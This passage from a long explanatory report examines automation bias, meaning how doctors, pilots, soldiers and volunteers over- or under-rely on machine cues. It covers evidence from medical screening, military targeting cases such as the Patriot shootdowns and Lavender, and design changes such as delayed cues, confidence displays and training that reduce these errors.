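The University of Zurich experiment with trainees, described earlier, doesn't answer this question either. Researchers could get a firmer answer by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then testing all of them without it. A second test later could show whether any loss of skill persists.

The effect on patients depends on how often doctors have to work without the software. If AI raises the adenoma detection rate by 9 percentage points when it is on (the smaller gain in the two trials) and lowers it by 6 when it is off, a clinic finds adenomas in more patients overall if it uses AI in more than 40% of colonoscopies. If the decline also affects doctors while the AI is on, the gain shrinks to 3 points, and the clinic has to use AI in more than two-thirds of colonoscopies.

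## Machine cues in military targeting

Armed forces use machine cues to find, identify and choose targets, and an operator who accepts a wrong cue may kill civilians or friendly troops. Procedures vary between countries and weapons, but in most decisions a sensor detects something, a machine makes a suggestion, and a person reviews it before an order to fire. For example, a drone might film a truck parked under trees, and software might label it a missile launcher, leaving a person to review that label.

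| Step | What happens to the truck | How an error can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software marks it in the drone's video | Analysts watch the marked truck and miss people nearby (attentional narrowing) |
| Classification | Software labels it a launcher and gives a score | An analyst accepts the label although the image doesn't support it (automation bias) |
| Nomination | The system adds it to a list of suggested targets | Staff work through the list and stop looking for threats that aren't on it |
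| Human review | An analyst checks what it is, where it is and who is near it | She takes the lack of a civilian flag to mean that no civilians are there |
| Approval | A commander orders the strike or refuses | He counts the analyst's agreement as separate evidence, though she relied on the same label |
| Assessment | A drone films the result | Staff record a destroyed launcher because they expected one |

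Having several people approve a strike may add little protection. Suppose an analyst and a commander would each accept one wrong label in five. If they judge the evidence separately and their errors are independent, they will both accept only 4% of wrong labels. If the commander relies on the analyst's judgment, that figure rises to 20%.

### Time, deception and feedback

Time pressure is a reason to worry about some military cues more than others. An air-defence crew may have only a minute to decide, less time than a radiologist can usually take over a difficult image. Some targeting is slower, and staff may study a building for days before anyone attacks it.

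Deception affects both kinds of decision. Unlike a tumour in medical screening, an enemy can respond to the software, using decoys to attract flags and camouflage to prevent them. Suppose an area contains 10 launchers and 990 ordinary trucks, and software flags 90% of the launchers and 1% of the trucks. About 48% of its flags are then correct. If the enemy adds 20 decoys and the software flags 16 of them, the share of correct flags falls to about 26%. The software works as well as before on launchers and trucks, so a test without decoys would not reveal the problem. Analysts may also miss it if the decoys fool people too.

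Targeting staff also get poor feedback. In cancer screening, a biopsy can show that a flag was wrong, and follow-up can reveal a missed cancer. Video of a burning truck shows that the weapon hit, but may not show what the truck was carrying. An operator who approves a wrong target may therefore count it as another success for the machine, and Parasuraman and Manzey thought such uneventful outcomes would strengthen complacency.

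### The wrong target on a pilot's map

*The Effects of Highlighting, Validity, and Feature Type on Air-to-Ground Target Acquisition* (Conejo, 1998), a thesis supervised by Christopher Wickens, reports an early flight-simulator experiment on what happens when a map highlights the wrong target. Conejo recruited 18 private pilots from instrument-flying classes. Before each of 20 approaches, they had ten seconds to study a map and a description of the target, such as a particular hill or building. They then flew towards it at low level with a moving map beside them. They called "target" when they thought they saw it, then "fire" if they were sure or "abort" if they decided it wasn't there, and rated their confidence as high or low.

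On some approaches, the map showed the target in bright red. On others, it highlighted a similar object nearby, and the real target was either in view or missing. Conejo warned the pilots that both kinds of error would occur but didn't tell them how often, and they never learned whether they had chosen correctly.

Correct highlights did not significantly help pilots. Pilots were right about 80% of the time without a highlight and slightly more often with a correct one, and took about 50 seconds to spot the target either way. Wrong highlights significantly reduced their accuracy but not their confidence. When the real target was missing, pilots were more likely to choose the wrong object, usually with high confidence, than to abort.

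The missing-target result has the same weakness as the arrow experiment by Warden and colleagues. Every approach without a highlight included the target, so nobody knows how often these pilots would have chosen a lookalike unaided when the target was missing. But accuracy also fell when the real target was in view, which is a fairer comparison.

Only 40% of the highlights were correct, well below the roughly 70% at which Wickens and Dixon found that aids tend to stop helping. This may be why the correct ones helped so little. The low accuracy also makes it more striking that the pilots were willing to follow the wrong ones, although without feedback they had little chance to learn how unreliable the highlights were.

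Conejo had planned to use pilots' confidence to distinguish between two explanations for low accuracy. High confidence would suggest that pilots trusted the map too much, and low confidence that they doubted themselves. Accuracy was low and confidence was high, but Conejo still thought that pilots might have doubted their memory of a map they had seen for ten seconds. A hazy memory could lead a pilot to follow the highlight, and she could then feel confident because her choice matched the map.

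In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007), 18 people decided which friendly units should fire at which enemy targets. Some automated aids only organised the relevant information, while others recommended a decision. Reliable aids made people faster. When the aids were more reliable overall, wrong recommendations reduced accuracy more than wrong information did. When the aids were less reliable, both kinds of error reduced accuracy.

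At the nomination step, a display that lists distances and unit types gives an officer information to compare, but if it recommends a pairing, she can approve it without making the comparison. Results from the experiments pooled by Onnasch and colleagues are consistent with this.

### A robot's advice on whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people would defer to a robot that gave random advice. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall which symbol it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times without learning whether any answer was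 right.

The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. The robot said that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs.

| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
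| Answers kept after the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

The robot disagreed half the time, so the loss over all decisions was about half the loss shown in the table. In the laboratory, overall accuracy would have fallen from 72% to about 63%.

The robot's appearance had little effect. A life-sized humanoid in the room influenced people no more than one on a screen. Online, people reversed 68% of their answers when an animated humanoid disagreed and 65% when a plain machine disagreed through a text box. People's opinion of the robot's ability mattered more, and those who thought it more capable than themselves were more likely to change their answers when it disagreed. On a five-point scale, the online participants rated the robots' ability at this task at 3.8 and their own at 2.9.

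Deferring to the robot would have been sensible if it had been as competent as participants assumed. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have inferred that it was faulty because it disagreed so often. This was possible in principle, because a robot that guesses at random will disagree with a person half the time, however accurate the person is. But a robot as accurate as the laboratory participants, making independent errors, would have disagreed in about five of the 12 decisions, and one that was right 95% of the time in about four. Nobody could reliably distinguish those robots from one that disagreed six times. The participants' mistake was to assume competence without evidence, and the experiment gave them almost no way to correct it.

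Participants showed some judgement in deciding whether to follow the robot's advice. Those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had started out more confident, and people were less willing to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures for identifying threats. An analyst can normally look at the image again, while these participants had only a fading memory of a symbol.

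People seem more sceptical when a machine offers moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, participants often questioned a robot adviser's understanding of right and wrong. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None mentioned following the robot blindly. Their written reasons are weaker evidence than their choices would be, because people who defer to a machine may still explain the decision as their own. Even an officer who sincerely rejects a machine's moral advice can go wrong by accepting its facts. For example, she may carefully weigh the ethics of striking a launcher when the machine has misidentified a water truck.

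### Friendly or enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by three features of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. They then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer.

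Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

The curve describes willingness to change an answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. A lower rate could mean that knowledgeable people resisted bad advice, or that they ignored good advice too. A separate analysis supports the first explanation for people who had done poorly in practice. As their AI background increased, the share of their advice-related changes that were correct rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

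Participants did barely better than guessing in the practice rounds, averaging 2.65 correct out of five even without a time limit. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart loses little by taking advice, so some of the apparent deference to the AI may have been reasonable. Participants who got every practice round right changed 18% of their answers after AI advice, compared with over 25% among those who got none right.

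Trained personnel might respond differently. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The main comparison used the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| | General public | Cadets |
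|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all trials counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same, as a share of trials with wrong advice, after adjustment | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of all trials counted | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets were less prone to automation bias but just as likely to reject good advice. The first conclusion looks sound as a description. Wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right, and the cadets probably had more right first answers. They therefore probably had more chances to be misled, so the true difference in resistance may be even larger than the table shows.

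The second conclusion is doubtful because the researchers define following advice as switching to it. A person whose first answer was correct had no reason to switch when the AI agreed, but would apparently count as rejecting its advice. The number of trials suggests that the researchers did not exclude such cases. With 702 people, five easier rounds and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, we would expect 1,560 trials, and they report 1,592. About half of those would have had correct advice, so 718 "rejections" would mean that people refused correct advice 90% of the time. It is much more likely that many of them had already answered correctly.

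The cause of the cadets' advantage is also uncertain. They knew more about AI, but they were much better at recognising the aircraft too. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill too roughly to remove its influence. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become more common. The cadets were also students, and they were not in combat when they took the survey.

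Cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and 4.6% when they described it as still being tested. The description made almost no difference among the general public. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right, so the description gave no information about its accuracy. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as good calibration, which it would be if the description were informative. An operator who trusts a test certificate is relying on the tests having resembled the battlefield, including any decoys.

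### The Patriot shootdowns

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew. In April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Researchers often cite both cases as examples of automation bias, but the official inquiries found many other causes.

The battery's system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, which published its summary in 2004, estimated that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

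| Kind of cause | What the British inquiry found |
|---|---|
| Classification | The criteria were broad, covering such missiles from around the world instead of the known threat from Iraq |
| Identification | The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic query, probably because its own equipment had failed |
| Information | The battery lacked its full communications equipment and had a limited picture of the airspace |
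| Training | The crew had practised recognising general threats more than spotting false alarms |
| Firing doctrine | If the crew had waited, the aircraft's changing path would probably have led the system to reclassify it |

The crew had almost no time to decide, and the track met the criteria for a missile. The most obvious independent check was the electronic query, and the aircraft's failure to reply seemed to confirm the machine's mistaken classification. Their decision is hard to call automation bias because they had little contrary evidence to ignore.

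They did have one reason to doubt the label, which was the number of friendly aircraft flying. A US Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries had engaged nine ballistic missiles. With so many friendly aircraft, even a very low misclassification rate would eventually produce a wrong flag, and any single unusual track was more likely to be friendly than the label suggested. A crew fearing for its life could hardly work that out in a minute, but the people who wrote the classification criteria and firing rules could have done so beforehand.

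The task force also found that the system operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software, an approach designed for heavy missile attacks. Horowitz and Kahn similarly describe a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to automated settings. If an army trains its crews to follow the machine, policy is at least partly responsible for their deference. Replacing the crew with equally well-trained people would probably not have changed the outcome.

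In a later report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco describe increasing reliance on automation as a defining feature of the next generation of air and missile defence systems.

### Lavender

The best-known allegations of machine-led targeting concern Lavender, a system Israel has used in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The Israeli military disputed the central claims.

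| Question | What the officers alleged | What the military said |
|---|---|---|
| What does Lavender do? | It marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants | It is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and the military does not use AI to identify militants |
| How much did people check? | Often about 20 seconds per person, mainly to confirm that the target was male | Analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal and military criteria |
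| How often was it wrong? | In about 10% of cases, which the army knew | It denied that the system produces a list of people approved for attack |

The military acknowledged the database and its use by analysts, but not the role the officers described. If the officers' two figures were both correct and all 37,000 people were on the list at once, about 3,700 of them were not militants. The figures do not show how many of those 3,700 the army attacked, or how often analysts removed people from the list.

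Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, consider the report that decisions took seconds likely incorrect. They think the system's use reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. This judgement is second-hand and appears in a footnote, so it isn't conclusive. But it also raises the possibility that the main decision was what confidence level the software had to reach before a name counted as a target.

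Even a careful analyst could not fully undo the effects of that decision. If a commander lowered the required score and many more names reached the list, an analyst could follow instructions exactly and still approve people whom the old threshold would have excluded. Kahn and colleagues make the general point that if procedures require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who set them, even if no operator is biased.

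Even if the 20-second figure were accurate, what the officer checked would matter more than how long it took. Confirming that a target is male cannot reveal that he is not a militant, so an officer could spend an hour on that question and catch none of the most important errors. With a reliable record showing that the person was a doctor who shared a fighter's name, an officer could reject the target in ten seconds.

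To establish automation bias, an investigator would need to know what evidence the analysts had besides the machine's output, whether any of it contradicted the output, and what the analysts did when it did. Neither the officers' accounts nor the military's denial includes this information.

### Faster targeting in current wars

The US military's main example is the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. Ukraine uses Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine battlefield data and provide recommendations.

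In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively. Kahn and colleagues cite a March Bloomberg report that information reached senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took. They describe such software as a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short time.

None of these figures measures how long anyone spent checking a target. Suppose staff once took 50 minutes to gather reports about a building and 10 minutes to examine them. If software gathers the reports in one minute, the total falls from an hour to 11 minutes, though staff spend as long checking as before. They could double their checking time and still finish in 21 minutes.

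But software that finds targets faster also gives reviewers more to review. The average time available for each is:

time per target = (number of reviewers × working time) / number of nominations

Twenty reviewers working 12 hours a day could spend about 29 minutes on each nomination if the software produced 500 a day, but less than three minutes if it produced 5,000. The calculation must include nominations that reviewers reject, so a count of targets attacked is not enough.

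A low rejection rate in real operations proves little by itself, because it could come from careless reviewers or very good software. Military investigators could learn more by mixing known false targets into the nominations during exercises and recording what reviewers opened and how many of the false targets they rejected.

### When a machine cue prevents a mistake

People also make terrible targeting errors while disregarding accurate machines. In 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew substituted their own judgement under extreme stress. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing, although crew members reported it descending. This suggests that some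 of them misread correct information because they expected an attack, so they may not have deliberately rejected the machine's advice.

Machine cues could also help with ordinary searches. Conejo describes a 1977 experiment by Scanlan in which people took 11 times as long to find a military vehicle in a simple realistic landscape as they did against a plain background, and 24 times as long in a complex landscape. A correct cue can remove much of that search and leave more time to check who else is nearby.

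Whether deference helps depends on how the machine's accuracy compares with the person's. Let p be the person's accuracy alone and q the machine's. If she switches to its answer in a share s of their disagreements, regardless of who is right, then:

change in accuracy = s × (q − p)

Participants in Holbrook's laboratory experiment were right 72% of the time and deferred to the robot in 58% of disagreements. If they had deferred at the same rate to a robot that was right 95% of the time, their accuracy would have risen by about 13 percentage points, to 85%. Always following that robot would have raised their accuracy to 95%, so they would have lost accuracy by deferring too rarely.

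As with screening software, overall accuracy can rise while one kind of error becomes more common. Suppose people assess 1,000 groups of fighters and 1,000 groups of civilians. Unaided, they miss 400 groups of fighters and mistake 100 groups of civilians for fighters, for an accuracy of 75%. With a machine's help, they miss 150 groups of fighters and mistake 150 groups of civilians for fighters. Their accuracy rises to 85%, but they might attack 50% more groups of civilians.

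## Designs and working practices that reduce the errors

Hospitals and armed forces often can't make the software they buy more accurate, but they can decide when people see its output, what form that output takes and how to train users. Researchers have tested many such changes, and most reduce one kind of error while leaving another unchanged or making it worse.

### Deciding before seeing the cue

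A box can't narrow a radiologist's first search if she sees it only afterwards, as with PRAIM's late warning. Mammography clinics traditionally used CAD this way, as a "second reader". The radiologist searched the image unaided, then went over it again with the marks on.

Twenty volunteers without medical training searched 1,000 mammograms for cancer in each of two sessions. A tenth of the images contained a cancer. In one session, boxes marking possible cancers appeared with the image. In the other, the volunteers first said whether there was a cancer, then saw any boxes and answered again. They missed 29% of the cancers when the boxes appeared with the image and 21% when the boxes came later, with no significant change in false alarms. The improvement came mainly from images with a box in the wrong place.

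When the box was on the cancer, however, the delay raised misses from 6% to 11%, perhaps because some volunteers were reluctant to abandon their first answer. The software in this experiment correctly boxed only 60% of the cancers, which made the delay look better than it might with more accurate software. If software boxed 90% of cancers and the delay still raised misses among those by five percentage points, detection of the other 10% would have to rise by 45 points to offset the extra misses.

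Deciding before they saw the AI's grade gave radiologists little protection against a wrong one. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment led by Filippo Pesapane, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's grades up or down by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's grade before deciding, they followed the wrong grade in 36.1% of the altered cases. When they decided first, they changed a correct grade to the AI's wrong one in 33.9%.

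Even that small difference may overstate the benefit of an unaided first look, because the first figure presumably includes cases in which a radiologist would have chosen the same wrong grade unaided, and the second excludes them. Looking first without the cue keeps it from influencing the search, but people can still change their minds after they see it.

The first look also has to be thorough. In *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) tested whether people search less carefully when they know help is coming. They asked 52 non-experts to find clusters of tiny calcium deposits in artificial images, with and without CAD. People's first search covered significantly less of the image when CAD marks were due to follow.

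Yet they found the unmarked clusters about as often as they did without CAD. They may have made up for the lighter search once the marks appeared, or they may have skipped places they could already rule out using peripheral vision. The result doesn't exclude a modest loss, and it comes from a short session. A radiologist who has relied on the second look for years might search less thoroughly than these volunteers did.

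Pesapane's group recommends that radiologists write down their impression before they see the AI's. This takes time, but it lets a clinic see how often its radiologists change their minds and whether the changes are improvements.

### Cues on request

A system can also show a cue only when the operator asks for one. Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020), in *Suspicious minds*, tested a version of CAD that showed no cues until people clicked on a suspicious spot. If the software had marked that spot, a coloured circle appeared with a score from 1 to 100. The software had marked 90% of the clusters and, on average, two harmless places per image.

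The marks brought no measurable gain. People found 65.7% of the clusters with them and 67.3% without. With the marks, people raised slightly fewer false alarms and took about a second longer over each image, but chance could explain all three differences.

Software that gives results only on request can't point out a cancer that nobody has noticed, but it can help people decide whether a suspicious spot they have already noticed is harmless. The absence of a mark can still mislead them. When participants clicked on a spot and no circle appeared, they typically reported a cluster there only about 1% of the time. Most of those spots were harmless, but the same habit would lead people to dismiss a real cluster that the software had missed.

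Radiologists seem to benefit more. Du-Crow and colleagues cite two studies in which on-request CAD improved radiologists' accuracy without raising recall rates. In one, the area under the curve rose from 0.83 to 0.86. Radiologists probably know which places to click on, so help with judging those places is more useful to them.

People may not request cues often enough for the cues to help. In another run of the 1,000-mammogram task, volunteers could choose to see the boxes after giving an answer, but did so for only about a third of the images. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared automatically, but their false alarm rate was 17% instead of 30%. On-request cues are therefore better suited to a clinic that is more concerned about needless recalls than missed cancers.

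### Graded marks and confidence scores

An ordinary CAD mark looks the same whether the evidence behind it is weak or overwhelming. In a laboratory study cited by Du-Crow and colleagues, Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe (2016) tested marks that also show how strong the evidence is. Non-experts saw six clusters of coloured dots, picked the one most likely to be a target and rated how sure they were. Some displays had a grey ring around any cluster that passed a threshold. Others had a ring around every cluster, with a stronger colour where the simulated software had more evidence.

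The graded rings helped people tell targets from other clusters without slowing them down. The advantage was weaker in a second experiment. In a third, with coloured asterisks instead of rings, grading only the marks above the threshold worked about as well as grading all six. This result is relevant to breast scans because a breast has no fixed set of objects to grade.

Bartlett and McCarley, by contrast, found no measurable benefit from telling people how strong an aid's evidence was. This may be because their participants judged one image at a time, while the people with the dots chose among six candidates. A graded mark helps with that choice even if people give it too little weight.

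Confidence displays have also helped professional pilots. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots flew a simulator with an aid that detected ice on the aircraft and advised on how to respond. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half also saw a continually updated display of its confidence. The pilots who saw the display had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working. Unlike an overall reliability figure, an updated display can show pilots which advice to doubt.

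A confidence score is useful only if it is higher for correct cues than for wrong ones. In the on-request experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues, the scores did not indicate whether a mark was correct. The researchers based each true mark's score on how easily people had found that cluster in an earlier study, then randomly assigned the false marks scores from the same distribution. People were still more likely to accept false marks with high scores than false marks with low ones.

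Another problem was that the true marks had the highest scores on the clusters that people could most easily find unaided, so the display was least convincing where people most needed help. Real software could have the same weakness if it is most confident about obvious tumours.

In a second experiment, some images also had an overall score from 1 to 10. People spent about two seconds longer on each image with a score and raised more false alarms on high-scoring images, but they did not find significantly more clusters.

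### Vaguer cues and marks on everything

If a precise mark narrows attention too much, a designer can make it less precise. The search model described earlier suggests that this need not cost much time. With 32 objects in the room, the model predicts 9.24 seconds for an unaided search and 4.89 seconds with a perfect arrow. A cue that only indicates the correct quarter of the room leaves about eight objects to search:

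4.6 + (8 × 0.29)/2 = 5.76 seconds

The vaguer cue, which indicates a quarter of the room, saves 80% as much time as the arrow and still makes the operator look for the target herself. However, she may neglect the rest of the room, just as she might neglect everything outside a box.

Evidence from luggage screening favours cues that mark a precise location. In *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task on Reliance*, Goh (2005) compared a green circle around a suspected target with a green border around the whole image. People relied on the circle more appropriately. Making the circle more reliable also improved their performance, but making the border more reliable hardly did. This may be because operators can check a circle by inspecting the marked spot, but must search the whole bag to refute a wrong border.

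When Goh removed the aid, people who had used it did better than people who had never had one, and those who had used the more reliable circle improved most. They had also spent longer looking at the targets. Beginners can apparently learn what a target looks like from a precise mark, which makes loss of skill somewhat less worrying, though experts have less to learn from it.

A different approach is to mark every candidate. In *Errors in Visual Search*, Li, Wolfe and Hulleman had people look for a T among Ls on a noisy background, and in half the displays they put a yellow box around each of the 24 letters. The boxes gave no hint about which letter was the T, so nobody could defer to them. People missed fewer of the faintest targets when the boxes were present, but the boxes made little difference for other targets.

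Such boxes seem to guide attention to the letters without making people better at recognising them. They made no clear difference to search time in one experiment but slowed people down in another when the target was easy to see. On a scan, the method would need software that can find every place worth inspecting. If the software left a cancer unmarked, the boxes on harmless tissue around it might make the cancer even easier to overlook.

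### Setting the threshold

Every system that marks some places and not others has a threshold. Lowering it reduces missed targets but adds wrong flags, and the number of wrong flags for each additional target found rises steeply. The table shows this for software with the same discriminability as in the earlier screening example, used on a population of 10,000 women, 50 of whom have cancer.

| Cancers flagged | Cancers not flagged | Healthy women flagged | Extra wrong flags per additional cancer flagged |
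|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (80%) | 10 | 424 | |
| 45 (90%) | 5 | 995 | 114 |
| 47.5 (95%) | 2.5 | 1,784 | 316 |
| 49.5 (99%) | 0.5 | 4,043 | 1,130 |

If a wrong flag takes ten seconds to dismiss, raising sensitivity from 80% to 90% adds 19 minutes of reading for each extra cancer flagged, and raising it from 95% to 99% adds over three hours. These figures leave out needless recalls and hold only if people keep taking the flags seriously. Nishikawa and colleagues reported in 2012 that radiologists responded to only 30% of correct CAD marks, which is understandable if most marks they see are wrong.

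Taib and colleagues argue that the threshold for marking should reflect how much missing marks harm readers' performance. A rough calculation shows that lowering the threshold helps more when radiologists take a missing mark to mean there is no cancer. Among 50 cancers, lowering it enough to raise the share marked from 90% to 95% marks 2.5 more. Suppose radiologists find 90% of marked cancers. If they would have found 70% of the extra 2.5 without marks, the change adds 0.5 detected cancers. If they rely on missing marks and would have found only 40%, it adds 1.25.

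The laboratory evidence on moving the threshold is limited. In the experiments with dot clusters, 12 people used simulated software that marked either 95% of targets and 20% of other clusters, or 80% of targets and 5% of other clusters. Their overall accuracy was about the same with both, whether targets were common or rare. The group was too small to rule out a modest difference.

A designer can also avoid relying on a single cut-off. Graded marks distinguish strong evidence from weak, and the PRAIM software had separate thresholds for its normal tag and its late warning.

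### When an explanation helps

Some systems also explain their advice, for example with a heatmap that colours the parts of an image that most influenced the software's output. In Pesapane's experiment, heatmaps roughly halved the rate at which radiologists followed the AI's wrong grades, from 36.1% to 17.8% when the AI's grade came first and from 33.9% to 17.2% when it came second. The least experienced radiologists improved most, from 41.7% to 20.0% when the grade came first.

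AuntMinnieEurope also reports that, after statistical adjustment, the odds of following a wrong grade fell by 44%, less than the 62% implied by the raw counts. Starting from a rate of 36%, a 44% drop in the odds would leave the rate at about 24%.

The order of the rounds is a bigger concern. The radiologists read the examinations unaided, then with the AI, then with the AI and heatmaps, with at least a month between rounds. By the third round they had seen every image twice and had already worked with an AI that was often wrong, so they might have followed fewer of its wrong grades even without the heatmaps.

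The way the researchers created the errors could also have favoured the heatmaps. They altered the AI's grade after the software had analysed the image. If the heatmap still came from the original analysis, a radiologist could have seen that it didn't match the grade. When software makes a genuine mistake, its heatmap reflects the same mistake and may make it more convincing.

In a 2026 study, *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people online to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. An AI then gave its answer, which was right half the time. About half the participants also saw how the car's features had influenced that answer. The researchers produced the wrong answers by manipulating the data that went into the model, so the explanations for those answers came from the same faulty analysis.

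People who found the AI more transparent trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the result. Both attitudes were associated with more switches from a right answer to a wrong one. But among people with similar trust and views of responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer such switches. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations both help and harm, and cite earlier experiments in which explanations made decisions worse.

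Their evidence for harm is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The correlations they report imply that people with explanations made about 1.1 wrong switches on average and people without them about 0.85, a difference that could be due to chance. They also measured trust and responsibility after the task, so people who had followed the AI may have described it more favourably to justify their choices.

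A simple rule helps to explain why explanations can work in either direction. Checking a cue is worthwhile when:

cost of checking < chance that the cue is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × loss avoided

Suppose an AI is wrong one time in ten, a check reveals 80% of its errors, and each missed error wastes ten minutes. A check is then worth up to 48 seconds of the operator's time, so a sensible operator skips it if it takes a minute. An explanation that reduces the check to 15 seconds makes it worthwhile. An explanation that only makes the AI seem competent discourages checking. If it convinces the operator that the AI is wrong one time in 20, she will think a check is worth only 24 seconds, although the AI's error rate has not changed.

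An explanation helps when it leads operators to evidence they can judge for themselves. In the emissions task by Beck and colleagues, highlighting the row and year from which the AI took a figure would help people spot a figure copied from the wrong place, but not errors that only someone who knew the reporting rules could recognise. Similarly, the car buyers could see that mileage had lowered the AI's estimate but could not easily tell whether the reduction was the right size.

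Marks on the image can serve as this kind of explanation. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that annotated advice made doctors outside radiology significantly more accurate at reading chest X-rays, while radiologists improved only slightly. The experiment, by Susanne Gaube and colleagues, used correct advice, so it doesn't show whether annotations help people reject bad advice.

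### Training and warnings

People can also learn to expect failures. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained engineering students on the simulated life-support system described earlier. They warned all the students that the aid could fail. During practice, it gave no alert for two of ten faults for half the students and worked perfectly for the rest.

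In the main session, the aid detected nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses. The students who had experienced misses had also checked the system's readings more often during quiet periods, clicking on them about 19 times a minute instead of 14. Only 23 students took part, but the gap in missed faults is unlikely to be due to chance.

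Three faults later, the aid missed another. This time 22% of the first group overlooked it, close to the 18% in the second. The first group had apparently learned from one real failure what the second had learned in training. The training was useful because it let students make their first mistake where it could do no harm.

The benefit did not extend to other kinds of failure. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of all the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. Conversely, in an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, people who had experienced wrong diagnoses during practice checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid gave no warning. Training therefore has to include both missed problems and wrong advice. It may also need repeating, because people could go back to checking less after long periods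 without a failure.

Explaining the errors to people can also help. In the earlier experiment with partners, Skitka gave students one of three briefings before they used the aid. Students told that they could check the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those told that they must check followed 3.31, not significantly fewer. Those taught about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, followed 2.59. None of the briefings reduced omission errors.

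*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result shows that training can reduce commission errors, but the best-informed students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, so the two findings are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate". Omission errors are harder to avoid because nothing on the screen shows students when to apply their training, so they have to keep checking the gauges throughout the session.

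The strength of a warning also matters. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a mild statement about the drawbacks of CAD had no effect on volunteers who searched mammograms. A stronger warning with clearer instructions reduced overreliance on CAD, including when cancers were rarer.

On-screen reminders have been less effective. In Skitka's experiment, the word "Verify" reduced neither omission nor commission errors. A reminder that appears with every cue, right or wrong, gives people no reason to check one cue more than another.

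### Accountability, partners and required thought

Making people answer for their decisions can encourage checking, but the effect depends on what they have to answer for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for other parts of the task did not reduce errors. Mosier and colleagues' attempt to make airline pilots feel accountable, described earlier, may have failed because pilots already expect to answer for their decisions.

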